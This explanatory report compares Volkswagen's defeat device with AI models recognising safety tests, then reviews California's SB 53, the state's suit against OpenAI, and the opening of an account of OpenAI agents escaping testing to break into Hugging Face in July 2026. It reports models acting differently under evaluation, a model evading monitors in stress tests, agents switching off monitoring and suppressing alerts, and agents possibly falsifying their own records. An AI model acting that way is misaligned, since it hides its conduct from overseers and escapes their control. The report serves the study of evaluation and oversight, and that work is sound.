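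Carmakers needed a certificate from the EPA to sell a car in the United States, and they did most of the testing themselves. The car ran on rollers in a laboratory while a driver followed a published schedule of speeds. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015), an analysis for Congress, describes two later checks. Carmakers tested some cars after production and reported the results, and the EPA tested a few dozen cars a year in its own laboratory. Neither check found anything wrong with the Volkswagens.

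European governments did more of the testing before sale and much less afterwards, and they missed the problem too. Who ran the test seems to have mattered less than the fact that everyone knew what was in it. Laboratory conditions can be easy to predict and therefore to beat, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

Regulators had seen this kind of cheating before. American law forbids any "defeat device", a part or program that disables a car's emissions controls, and the EPA had already accused Volkswagen in 1973 of fitting one. In 1998 seven makers of truck engines settled similar charges for more than a billion dollars. Their software had let trucks pass the federal test and then emit up to three times the legal limit on the highway.

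Volkswagen's software compared the car's speed, running time, steering and surrounding air pressure with the pattern of the official test. The test is run on rollers, where the wheels spin but nobody steers. When the pattern matched, the software turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving it cut them back, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

### Three cars on the road

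The researchers found this fraud by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, knew that diesels in Europe polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. It wanted to show European lawmakers that cleaner diesels were possible, so it commissioned tests of the American versions, which had to meet a stricter limit. A team at West Virginia University won the contract, worth about $69,000 according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

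In spring 2013 the team fitted three diesel cars with portable exhaust analysers. They drove the cars on five routes in California, through city traffic, along highways and up a mountain road, and drove one of them nearly 4,000 kilometres to Seattle and back. Thompson, Carder and colleagues reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014) that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and another 5 to 20 times. They did not name the makes, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that both were Volkswagens. The third car, a BMW, stayed at or below the limit except on the mountain road, where it emitted about ten times as much.

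The two Volkswagens were also tested on rollers at the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state regulator. They averaged 0.022 and 0.016 grams of NOx per kilometre there, below the limit of about 0.043 that they had exceeded on the road.

Thompson and colleagues had ruled out some innocent explanations. A scan had shown no engine faults, and the cars were too new for their emissions systems to have worn out. Engines usually emit more NOx when they start cold, but the road tests began with warm engines, which should have lowered the road figures. One of the Volkswagens met the limit when it cruised steadily on flat highway, so its equipment could work outside the laboratory. The team still confined its conclusions to three cars and accused nobody of cheating.

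By October 2014, the ICCT had assembled road data from 97 trips in 15 diesel cars (ICCT, 2014). The cars' NOx emissions averaged about seven times the European limit. Regulators could not infer a defeat device from this gap, because a car without one can pass a gentle laboratory test and still exceed the limit on a steep hill.

### The admission

When American regulators asked about the results, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 it announced a voluntary recall to update the software. CARB tested repaired cars the following spring and found that they still emitted far too much on the road. Its engineers then varied the tests to find the cause, and none of Volkswagen's explanations fitted the results.

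The regulators made clear they would not certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels without a proper explanation. Volkswagen engineers admitted to CARB on 3 September 2015 that they had used a defeat device, according to a timeline by the West Virginia team's research centre, CAFEE (2019). The EPA and California announced the violations on 18 September in CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

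Evidence alone had not been enough, since Volkswagen had known about the road results for more than a year. The regulators also controlled a certificate the company needed for next year's cars. The United States had no comparable leverage over Russia when it complained about the 9M729 missile.

Volkswagen's cars had emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. The software was in about 482,000 cars in the United States, according to Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing*, and reportedly in 11 million worldwide. In 2016 the company agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion in the United States, mostly on buying back cars and compensating owners. The next year it pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. Courts in the United States and Germany convicted several engineers and managers.

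The BMW's results suggest that Volkswagen could have complied. Yacobucci points out that cutting back the controls allowed better performance or fuel economy on the road.

### Did the reforms work?

The EPA changed its tests within a week of the announcement. It told every carmaker in a letter that it was adding checks to look for defeat devices. The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015) reproduces the letter. Christopher Grundler, an EPA official, said the agency would not tell the companies what the checks were.

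The new checks soon caught other carmakers. In January 2017 the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of using undisclosed software in about 104,000 diesels, and the company settled two years later for roughly $800 million without admitting guilt. In 2020 Daimler, the maker of Mercedes-Benz, agreed to pay $1.5 billion over similar charges. Both companies' cars had received certificates under the old system, which is good evidence that unannounced tests find problems that a known test misses.

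European officials had begun to draft an on-road test before the scandal. Since September 2017 new models in the European Union have had to pass one with a portable analyser on board. The rules at first allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx on the road and later reduced that margin. Since 2020 national authorities have also had to run yearly tests on a number of cars already on the market.

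Researchers using roadside sensors have found that diesels approved under the road test emit much less NOx than those approved before it. The drop comes from cleaner equipment, which carmakers had little reason to fit or fully use when passing the laboratory test was enough. The road test covers only a set range of temperatures, altitudes and driving styles, and a car may still pollute heavily outside that range. Millions of older diesels also remained in use.

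### How often AI models recognise a test

A safety evaluation of an AI model works somewhat like the rollers. A developer might give an agent a set of factory readings that exceed a legal threshold, tell it to avoid a penalty, and record whether it falsifies them. The developer hopes the model would behave the same way in a real factory. It may not if it shows *evaluation awareness*, meaning that it recognises it is being tested, because that recognition may change its behaviour. The term does not imply that the model is conscious.

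*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 AI models could tell tests from real use. It showed them 746 transcripts of AI models at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the user seemed to have a genuine need for the answer. A model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The scores ran from 0.76 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models studied from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest scored highest.

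These figures depend heavily on the choice of transcripts. In one experiment, every model, whichever company made it, rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic. The choice of model to write a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings, when ideally it would account for none. Asking the question may also make a model suspect a test, and the researchers had to assume that the models answered honestly. Most importantly, a model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility otherwise.

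Researchers can study whether a model recognises a test unprompted by searching its output and chain of thought for remarks about tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did this with four models. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and received tasks in which it could sabotage safety research. Another model played the human users and supplied the results of the assistant's commands.

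Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases when it answered without a chain of thought, and in 36.3% when it used one. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1% of cases, respectively. The researchers counted even passing or hypothetical remarks, and the models often went on to treat the task as real. None of the four models was found to sabotage the work, though the two Claude models often openly refused to help. OpenAI's GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the institute could not see its full chain of thought.

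A model may mention being tested less often without recognising fewer tests. The early Opus 4.5 mentioned it about half as often as Sonnet 4.5, yet was slightly better at picking out the sabotage tests when the researchers asked. Anthropic has also looked for signs of suspicion in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the company's findings, reports signs of suspicion in about 29% of test transcripts for Claude Mythos Preview, including cases where the model did not voice it.

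Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* that in 14% of samples GPT-5 showed awareness that its alignment (whether it follows its developers' intentions) was being tested. In preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the group saw no serious misconduct, but the model mentioned testing so often that the group thought the results gave little evidence either way. gentic.news quotes the group's statement in *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*.

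### Recognition without a cheating engineer

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect the test and change what the car did. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to, through training meant for something else. The clearest measurement of this comes from *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo. They studied a stage in the training of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed to improve its abilities and came before any safety training. This stage used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model's successful attempts at a task, making similar attempts more likely.

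The researchers tested successive versions of the model on scenarios about honesty and obedience. The share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of its training tasks were of that kind. On tests of engineering ability the share stayed at zero, but in both kinds of test the model increasingly reasoned about how somebody might grade or monitor its work. Such reasoning may help a model earn rewards on many tasks, which would explain why training encourages it. This reasoning also increased in a scenario where the length of the model's chains of thought barely changed, so longer chains of thought do not explain the rise.

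Investigators at Volkswagen could look for the people who had ordered the software and ask them why. An AI developer may be as surprised as anyone by its model's behaviour, and cannot remove it by deleting a line of code. Recognising a test is not cheating in itself, though, and a car that detected the rollers but left its emissions controls alone would have broken no law. Over the same stretch of o3's training, the rate of misconduct rose or stayed about as high in many of the scenarios, so more reasoning about grading and monitoring did not bring better behaviour there.

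### Does recognition change behaviour?

Anthropic ran a more direct test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, altering the model's internal activity to suppress remarks about being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models (2026)* reports that in some cases the model then misbehaved more often in scenarios built to tempt it. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the model's apparent suspicion and observed the result. But the alteration may have had other effects that caused some of the misbehaviour.

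The evidence on GPT-5 is weaker. Across Apollo Research's 24 scenarios, the model deceived less in those where it mentioned testing more often. But when Apollo compared samples within single scenarios, it found no consistent link, and it withdrew its earlier interpretation that the model behaved well because it recognised a test. Some scenarios may have led to both more remarks about testing and less deception. Apollo still could not rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in tests than elsewhere.

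Safety training can make the question harder to answer. In one scenario about falsifying logs, o3's rate of misconduct fell from 95.2% before safety training to 0.7% in the released version, and the rate at which it reasoned about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The researchers at OpenAI and Apollo could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or had only stopped writing down its thoughts about grading and oversight.

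Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model may do something harmful in a scenario it takes for a simulation because it expects no real consequences. Developers therefore need to interpret failures as well as passes, though a failure usually gives them more to investigate.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI systems are unsafe, and a test catches 90% of unsafe systems and never fails a safe one. If no system recognises the test, 10 unsafe systems and all 900 safe ones pass, so a system that has passed has about a 1% chance of being unsafe.

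Now suppose that half the unsafe systems recognise the test and behave well. Those 50 pass. The test catches 45 of the other 50 and misses 5, so 55 unsafe systems pass in total.

| Unsafe systems that recognise the test and behave well | Unsafe systems that pass | Safe systems that pass | Risk after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 900 | 1.1% |
| Half | 55 | 900 | 5.8% |
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |

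In general, if d is the test's detection rate and r the share of unsafe systems that recognise the test and behave well, an unsafe system passes with probability

m = r + (1 − r) × (1 − d).

The paint-factory formula, with m as a cheat's chance of passing, then gives the probability that a system that has passed is safe.

When r is 1, as it was for Volkswagen's software in the laboratory, a pass tells the examiner nothing.

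If the same 50 systems recognise the test both times, running it again reduces the risk only from 5.8% to 5.3%, and no number of repetitions can bring it below about 5%. If no system recognised the test and its misses were independent, two passes would reduce the risk to about 0.1%. A different kind of test, one that those 50 systems do not recognise, would reduce the risk far more than repeating the same one.

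In this formula, r is the share of *unsafe* systems that recognise a test and then hide what they would otherwise do. No one has measured that. The rates above measure how often models mention a test or can pick one out, so they should not be used as r. Specialists disagree about how serious the problem already is. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warns that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks for long-term goals. Both may be right, since Selsam is describing a trend and Mallen is judging today's models.

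### Realistic tests and monitoring in use

The obvious remedy is to make the test look like real use. Souly and colleagues built an imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that copied its tools and the way it handles requests. They ran ordinary coding tasks through it and asked models to tell the results from records of real use at the researchers' institute. Most models did no better than chance, and the best, the early version of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

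The models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios because those tasks were unusually sensitive. More realistic tests cannot remove that clue, since few developers yet give models the jobs in which sabotage would matter most. Souly and colleagues reply that a model given the same job in real life would be just as likely to treat it as a test, so its behaviour in the test would still be representative. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on the real job closely resembling the test, which developers can check only once models are used for such jobs.

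Developers can also build tests from real work. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Such tasks are a more natural sample than invented dilemmas, but they include few of the rare situations that worry people most. OpenAI cautions that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in every setting.

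Monitoring a model in use is the nearest equivalent to the roadside exhaust sensor. OpenAI now runs automatic checks for misaligned behaviour whenever Astra uses tools for outside customers. These checks catch behaviour that no test provoked, but only once it is under way. They also rely partly on the chain of thought, which the model itself writes, and Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. In stress tests where OpenAI's testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Overall, though, OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules.

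The West Virginia team had an easier job than evaluators of AI models do. Their analyser measured the regulated gas directly, while monitoring an AI model requires judging whether a long series of actions amounts to misconduct. They could also test cars on the road without Volkswagen's help, whereas outside evaluators of an unreleased AI model depend on the developer for access.

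## California's frontier AI law

Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing the gravest risks, follow it, and report certain accidents. The law grew out of an expert report that took "trust but verify" as its guiding idea. Companies in California can still release an AI model without anyone's permission, whereas Volkswagen needed a certificate from a regulator before it could sell a diesel car in the United States.

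### The report of June 2025

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports that critics had objected to the bill's new liability for harm caused by AI and its requirement that developers be able to shut down their models. Newsom then asked three scholars for advice: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. On 17 June 2025 their team responded with *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which set out eight principles and took no position on any particular bill.

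In the report, "trust but verify" meant that the state should draw on the companies' expertise, because they know most about their own models, while also setting up robust ways to check their safety claims independently. At the time there was often little to check. The report found that developers did not routinely disclose how they obtained their data, how they tested models before release, or what happened after release. Much of its advice was therefore about getting companies to disclose such information.

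The report drew on three earlier cases: the internet, consumer products (chiefly tobacco), and energy. The internet's first engineers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another, and their successors have struggled to add security ever since, which suggests that early design choices are hard to undo. Cigarette makers' own researchers had linked smoking to cancer by the 1950s, but the companies told the public for decades that the link was unproven. Exxon's scientists forecast global warming quite accurately from the late 1970s, while the company stressed the uncertainty.

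The analogy has a weak point. A court that obtained the tobacco companies' files could learn the truth about smoking because the companies knew it. An AI developer may not know what its own model will do, especially if the model behaves differently during testing, so its files may show only that the developer was guessing.

The report recommended public disclosure, whistleblower protections, a system for reporting harmful incidents, thresholds that the state could revise, and legal "safe harbours" so that outside researchers could test models without fear of being sued. SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, largely adopted these ideas, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). The law left out the safe harbours.

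### Who the law covers

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which it defines as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later training that refines the model. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 116 days to perform that many. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

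In October 2025, outside analysts thought that only a few models had passed the compute threshold, including some from OpenAI and xAI. Singer and Phillips-Robins pointed out that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had not, although American government tests had found them far easier to hijack than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Training methods that use less compute could also put models with dangerous abilities below the threshold. The state's technology department must report every year from 2027 on whether to change the definitions. Meanwhile, a company's own training records determine whether it has reached the 10²⁶ threshold, so applying the law starts with the company declaring that it is covered.

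### What California trusts and what it can check

Companies' main duty is to write a safety framework that explains how they test their models for catastrophic risk, what protections they apply, how they respond to dangerous incidents, and how they stop thieves from copying a model. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

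California trusts a developer to choose its own tests, danger levels and safeguards, but requires it to follow them. The law also lets the developer revise these choices, even to lower its standards, as long as it publishes the new version within 30 days and gives a reason.

The framework must also cover models that only the company's staff use. This is sensible, because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has heard of it.

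Besides the framework, the law produces several kinds of record that somebody could compare with other evidence.

| Record | Who sees it | What an outsider could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public | The company's later conduct, where visible |
| Report on each new model | The public, with redactions | Researchers' own tests of the released model |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Very little, unless an employee speaks up |
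| Incident report | The Office of Emergency Services | Accounts from victims and security firms |
| Whistleblower's report | The authorities, or managers inside the company | The company's internal files |

A large developer must include the results of its catastrophic risk assessments in the report on each new model, and say how far outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must keep the unredacted text for five years. The inspectors in South Africa needed much older records. By default, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models every three months.

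Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The limit is 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger, according to the California Assembly's (2025) analysis of the bill. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature reasons that only mandatory, standardised reports will give the government timely and accurate information. The public won't see those reports because *SB 53* exempts them, along with the risk summaries and the whistleblowers' reports, from the state's public records law. From 2027 the emergency office must publish a yearly summary that names no company.

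Whistleblowers are the most independent of the five sources because they can contradict everything the company has written. SB 53 forbids retaliation against them and requires large developers to set up an anonymous channel for warnings. But it defines a protected employee as someone whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes contractors and ordinary engineers who happen to discover a problem. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments added this limit. "Illusion" is too strong, because California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report a breach of the law to the authorities. However, that law may not help someone who reports a danger that is legal.

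Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a large developer fails to publish or report what the act requires, breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time are exempt.

A $1 million fine is only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company in this group. Suppose a company could earn an extra $50 million by skipping a safeguard it had promised and releasing a model early. By the deterrence formula from the paint factory example, the fine would stop it only if the chance of being caught and fined exceeded 50/51, or about 98%. The chance needed is probably lower in practice, because several violations would cost the company more, and a scandal more still.

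SB 53 does not require outside audits. A developer must describe how it uses outside evaluators, but it could truthfully say that it hardly uses them. A July 2025 version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

### The first year

Companies published frameworks. Anthropic, for example, released one written for the law in December 2025 and kept its older voluntary policy. The confidential half of the system is much harder for outsiders to judge, because only people with access to the emergency office's files know how many incident reports arrived or what they contained.

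Within weeks, in February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating its own framework by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high risk for cyberattacks. Midas argued that this required extra safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work by themselves for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied. The dispute was largely about the meaning of a sentence OpenAI had written, so testing the model would not have resolved it.

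The case shows that companies have an incentive to make vague promises, because they are much more likely to be caught breaking precise ones. Emissions law avoided this problem by setting the limit in grams.

The best general measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities. (They include Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California Report.) It scores companies out of 100 on what they reveal about how they build a model, what the model can do, and how people use it. In the December 2025 edition, the average was about 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed the questions and added new companies, so the drop overstates how much any one company reduced its disclosure. The scores also predate the law taking effect, so they can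 serve only as a baseline. A developer could comply fully with SB 53 and still leave many of the index's questions unanswered, because the act is about catastrophic risk and does not require developers to disclose where their training data came from.

The biggest weakness to appear in 2026 was the definition of an incident. SB 53 requires a report in four cases:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model that results in death or injury
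- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

When OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, nobody was reported hurt, and nothing published suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion. So only the deception clause could apply, and lawyers could argue about nearly every phrase in it. Singer and Phillips-Robins had correctly warned in October 2025 that the bar was much higher than in earlier drafts, and that governments might learn less as a result.

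The deadline is also flawed because it runs from the day the company discovers the incident, which gives companies with poor monitoring more time to report. According to the state's later complaint, OpenAI claimed to have learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it.

### The suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack. At the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November. His office said that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions and that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

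The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are self-reported cases, not confirmed cyberattacks.

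Bonta based the suit on two older laws. One bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other lets the state act against a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community. He is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum. But he also wants the court to make OpenAI hand over any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates, which could matter much more. The nuisance claim is about dangerous testing itself, regardless of what the company had written in its framework.

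OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit singled out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory had found. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he listed the company's steps since July, including stronger safeguards and the publication of technical and independent reports. He has a point about openness, since the state's account of the incident includes a good deal of information that OpenAI disclosed. A court will have to decide whether that is enough, and none had ruled on the allegations by early December.

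The suit does show a use for public promises that SB 53's critics tend to overlook. It is hard to accuse a company of misleading anyone about its monitoring if it has said nothing about it. Each published framework gives the attorney general more statements to check against internal records, if he can get those records.

### Carnegie's assessment

Six days before the suit, the Carnegie Endowment published a long guide to putting the law into practice. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that a government that acts too early may entrench bad rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed. They see SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma because it produces evidence on which to base later laws. They call it a critical first step and say others should follow.

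They want California to build up its supply of evaluators, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems take over the work of designing their successors. Some of the administrative choices they discuss will determine how much the law can reveal, such as how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports. If the state required a report of every loss of control, and five companies each had 80 in a year, the emergency office would have to pick out the important ones from 400 reports.

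According to the Carnegie paper, the approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. That overstates what SB 53 currently does. Officials receive documents, which in arms control would be called declarations, and the attorney general can sue over false ones. But the act gives no inspector a routine right to enter a laboratory, question staff or run a test, so officials have little means of verifying what the documents say.

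The guide also comes from people close to the policy, so it is not an outside check on whether the 2025 idea worked. Scott Singer, its lead writer, was also a lead writer of the California Report, and Cuéllar and Ian Klaus worked on both. Cuéllar has since moved to Anthropic, and another of the guide's writers has moved to the emergency office that receives the companies' reports. These ties don't make their conclusions wrong, and they are frank about the gaps.

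### From declarations towards inspectors

Other states copied California's model before anyone knew how well it worked. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

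California then began to prepare for outside checks with two laws signed in 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for *independent verification organizations*, private bodies that can assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. In September Newsom issued an executive order directing state agencies to speed up both, and convened four outside experts to recommend further changes, as Random Lengths News reported.

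The result, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November, two days after the suit. It proposes that the state set minimum safety standards, where SB 53 lets each company write its own, and that licensed evaluators examine models throughout training and use. It would also have companies

- report most critical incidents within 48 hours
- demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency
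- disclose how much compute they devote to automating AI research.

The state could order a shutdown itself if a company refused to act, and could limit the use of AI to design AI. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the experts also suggested that officials might assign the evaluators instead of letting companies hire them, since much of an audit's value depends on who chooses them.

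Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast and wants the plan enacted, adds that companies would have to report any loss of control, even if it hurt no one. An evaluator would have to check each shutdown plan, including whether the model might resist or copy itself elsewhere, and the state would see the evaluators' unredacted findings. The company would have to prove that it complied. If it couldn't, a court could make that proof a condition of any further development, much like the certificate that Volkswagen needed.

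These proposals would fix several faults that appeared in the law's first year, and the wider duty to report would have covered the July attack. The compute disclosures look harder to check. Electricity bills and chip purchases can show roughly how much computing a company does, much as power records helped the inspectors in South Africa, but they can't show which computing was used for research by AI systems. Wiblin warns that a company could relabel this work unless the law defines it carefully.

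None of this was law in early December 2026. The legislature was due back on 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, was to take office in January. Becerra had welcomed the ideas on standards, verification, reporting and shutdown but had not mentioned the cap on self-improvement. A bill passed in the ordinary way in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. Legislators can make a bill take effect immediately with a two-thirds vote in each house, or save some months by passing it in a special session. Wiblin thinks that AI systems could begin to do nearly all the work of building their successors as early as summer 2027, in which case the ordinary timetable would be too slow. That forecast is contested and would be a weak basis for a legislative timetable, but the incidents of 2026 are reason enough to avoid delay.

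### Too trusting, too heavy, or not California's business

Many critics think that SB 53 is too lenient on companies. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes how industry lobbying weakened the bill and led to the removal of provisions on safety and liability. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators amended the bill to address its opponents' concerns after a version of it had already passed the same committee by ten votes to none.

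Defenders answer that the stricter SB 1047 was vetoed and so checked nobody, whereas a modest law can reveal enough to justify a stronger one. The events of 2026 partly support this argument, since legislators returned to the subject within a year. But they were responding mainly to a break-in at another company, which became public because the victim noticed it. From the outside, SB 53's own reports seem to have had little to do with it.

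Industry groups made the opposite complaint, that the law adds paperwork and exposes trade secrets, and that a company operating in fifty states could face fifty sets of rules. SB 53's own burden seems light. Companies below $500 million in revenue are exempt from most of it, and larger ones may redact their trade secrets. Many of the larger companies had already promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. The complaint about multiple rules is stronger. After a single accident, a developer may soon have to work out whether it meets several definitions and report it on several deadlines, while its engineers should be containing it. The November plan would also be far more burdensome than SB 53, since companies would have to give evaluators continuous access and meet standards they had not written.

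The constitutional objection is that AI crosses state lines and affects national security, so Congress should regulate it. This argument has some merit, because the federal government has secret intelligence and weapons laboratories that a state emergency office lacks, and these help in judging whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. That December, Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

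Supporters reply that Congress has passed nothing to replace SB 53, and an executive order alone cannot cancel a state law. The act also allows the federal government to take over part of its work, because the emergency office may accept reports made under equivalent federal rules. California has an unusual claim to act, since 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies are based there, according to the Governor of California (2025).

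Courts may be a greater threat than Congress. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation, because it probably violated the companies' freedom of speech. Developers could challenge mandatory safety reports on similar grounds. Wiblin expects such claims against the November proposals, along with arguments that California is regulating beyond its borders and that an emergency shutdown denies a company a fair hearing. A requirement to report facts about accidents is probably easier to defend than a requirement to give opinions about risk.

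### The power to compel

Attorney General Bonta has stronger powers than the American inspectors at Votkinsk, who could protest, take photographs and call Washington when the plant's managers refused to let them scan a missile. If a company ignores his subpoena, he can ask a judge to enforce it, and the judge can punish a company that still refuses. If he wins at trial, the court can order OpenAI to change its practices. Treaty partners have no such court, and the United States found no one who could settle its dispute with Russia over the 9M729 missile.

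Unlike the Americans in the INF talks, a state regulator also does not have to accept inspections of itself in exchange for inspecting a company, so it can ask for closer inspection than rival governments would ever grant each other. The company still has secrets worth protecting, but a judge can order both sides to keep them confidential.

California's law is also harder to walk away from than an arms control treaty. Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START with a speech. An AI company that left California would have to move or replace its researchers, and some of the state's rules might still apply if it did business there.

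Compelling disclosure also has weaknesses. According to the state, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The company says it has engaged constructively. Either way, Attorney General Bonta went to court without the full list of incidents he wanted, and a trial may take years, during which the company will train several more models. Unlike the EPA, which could withhold a certificate from Volkswagen, he has nothing to withhold in the meantime.

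A regulator also has to know what to ask for, which is the old problem of completeness. A subpoena can obtain only evidence that exists, so it cannot supply the missing facts if a company never recorded what its agents did or if an agent could alter the record. Early in October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

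## The 2026 Hugging Face break-in and the records AI agents leave

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face. They left more text than any team could read, including their commands, their messages to one another and their chains of thought. Yet OpenAI did not discover that the agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended. The two investigations that followed reached different conclusions about what the agents were trying to achieve and whether they succeeded in falsifying their own records.

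### Who noticed first

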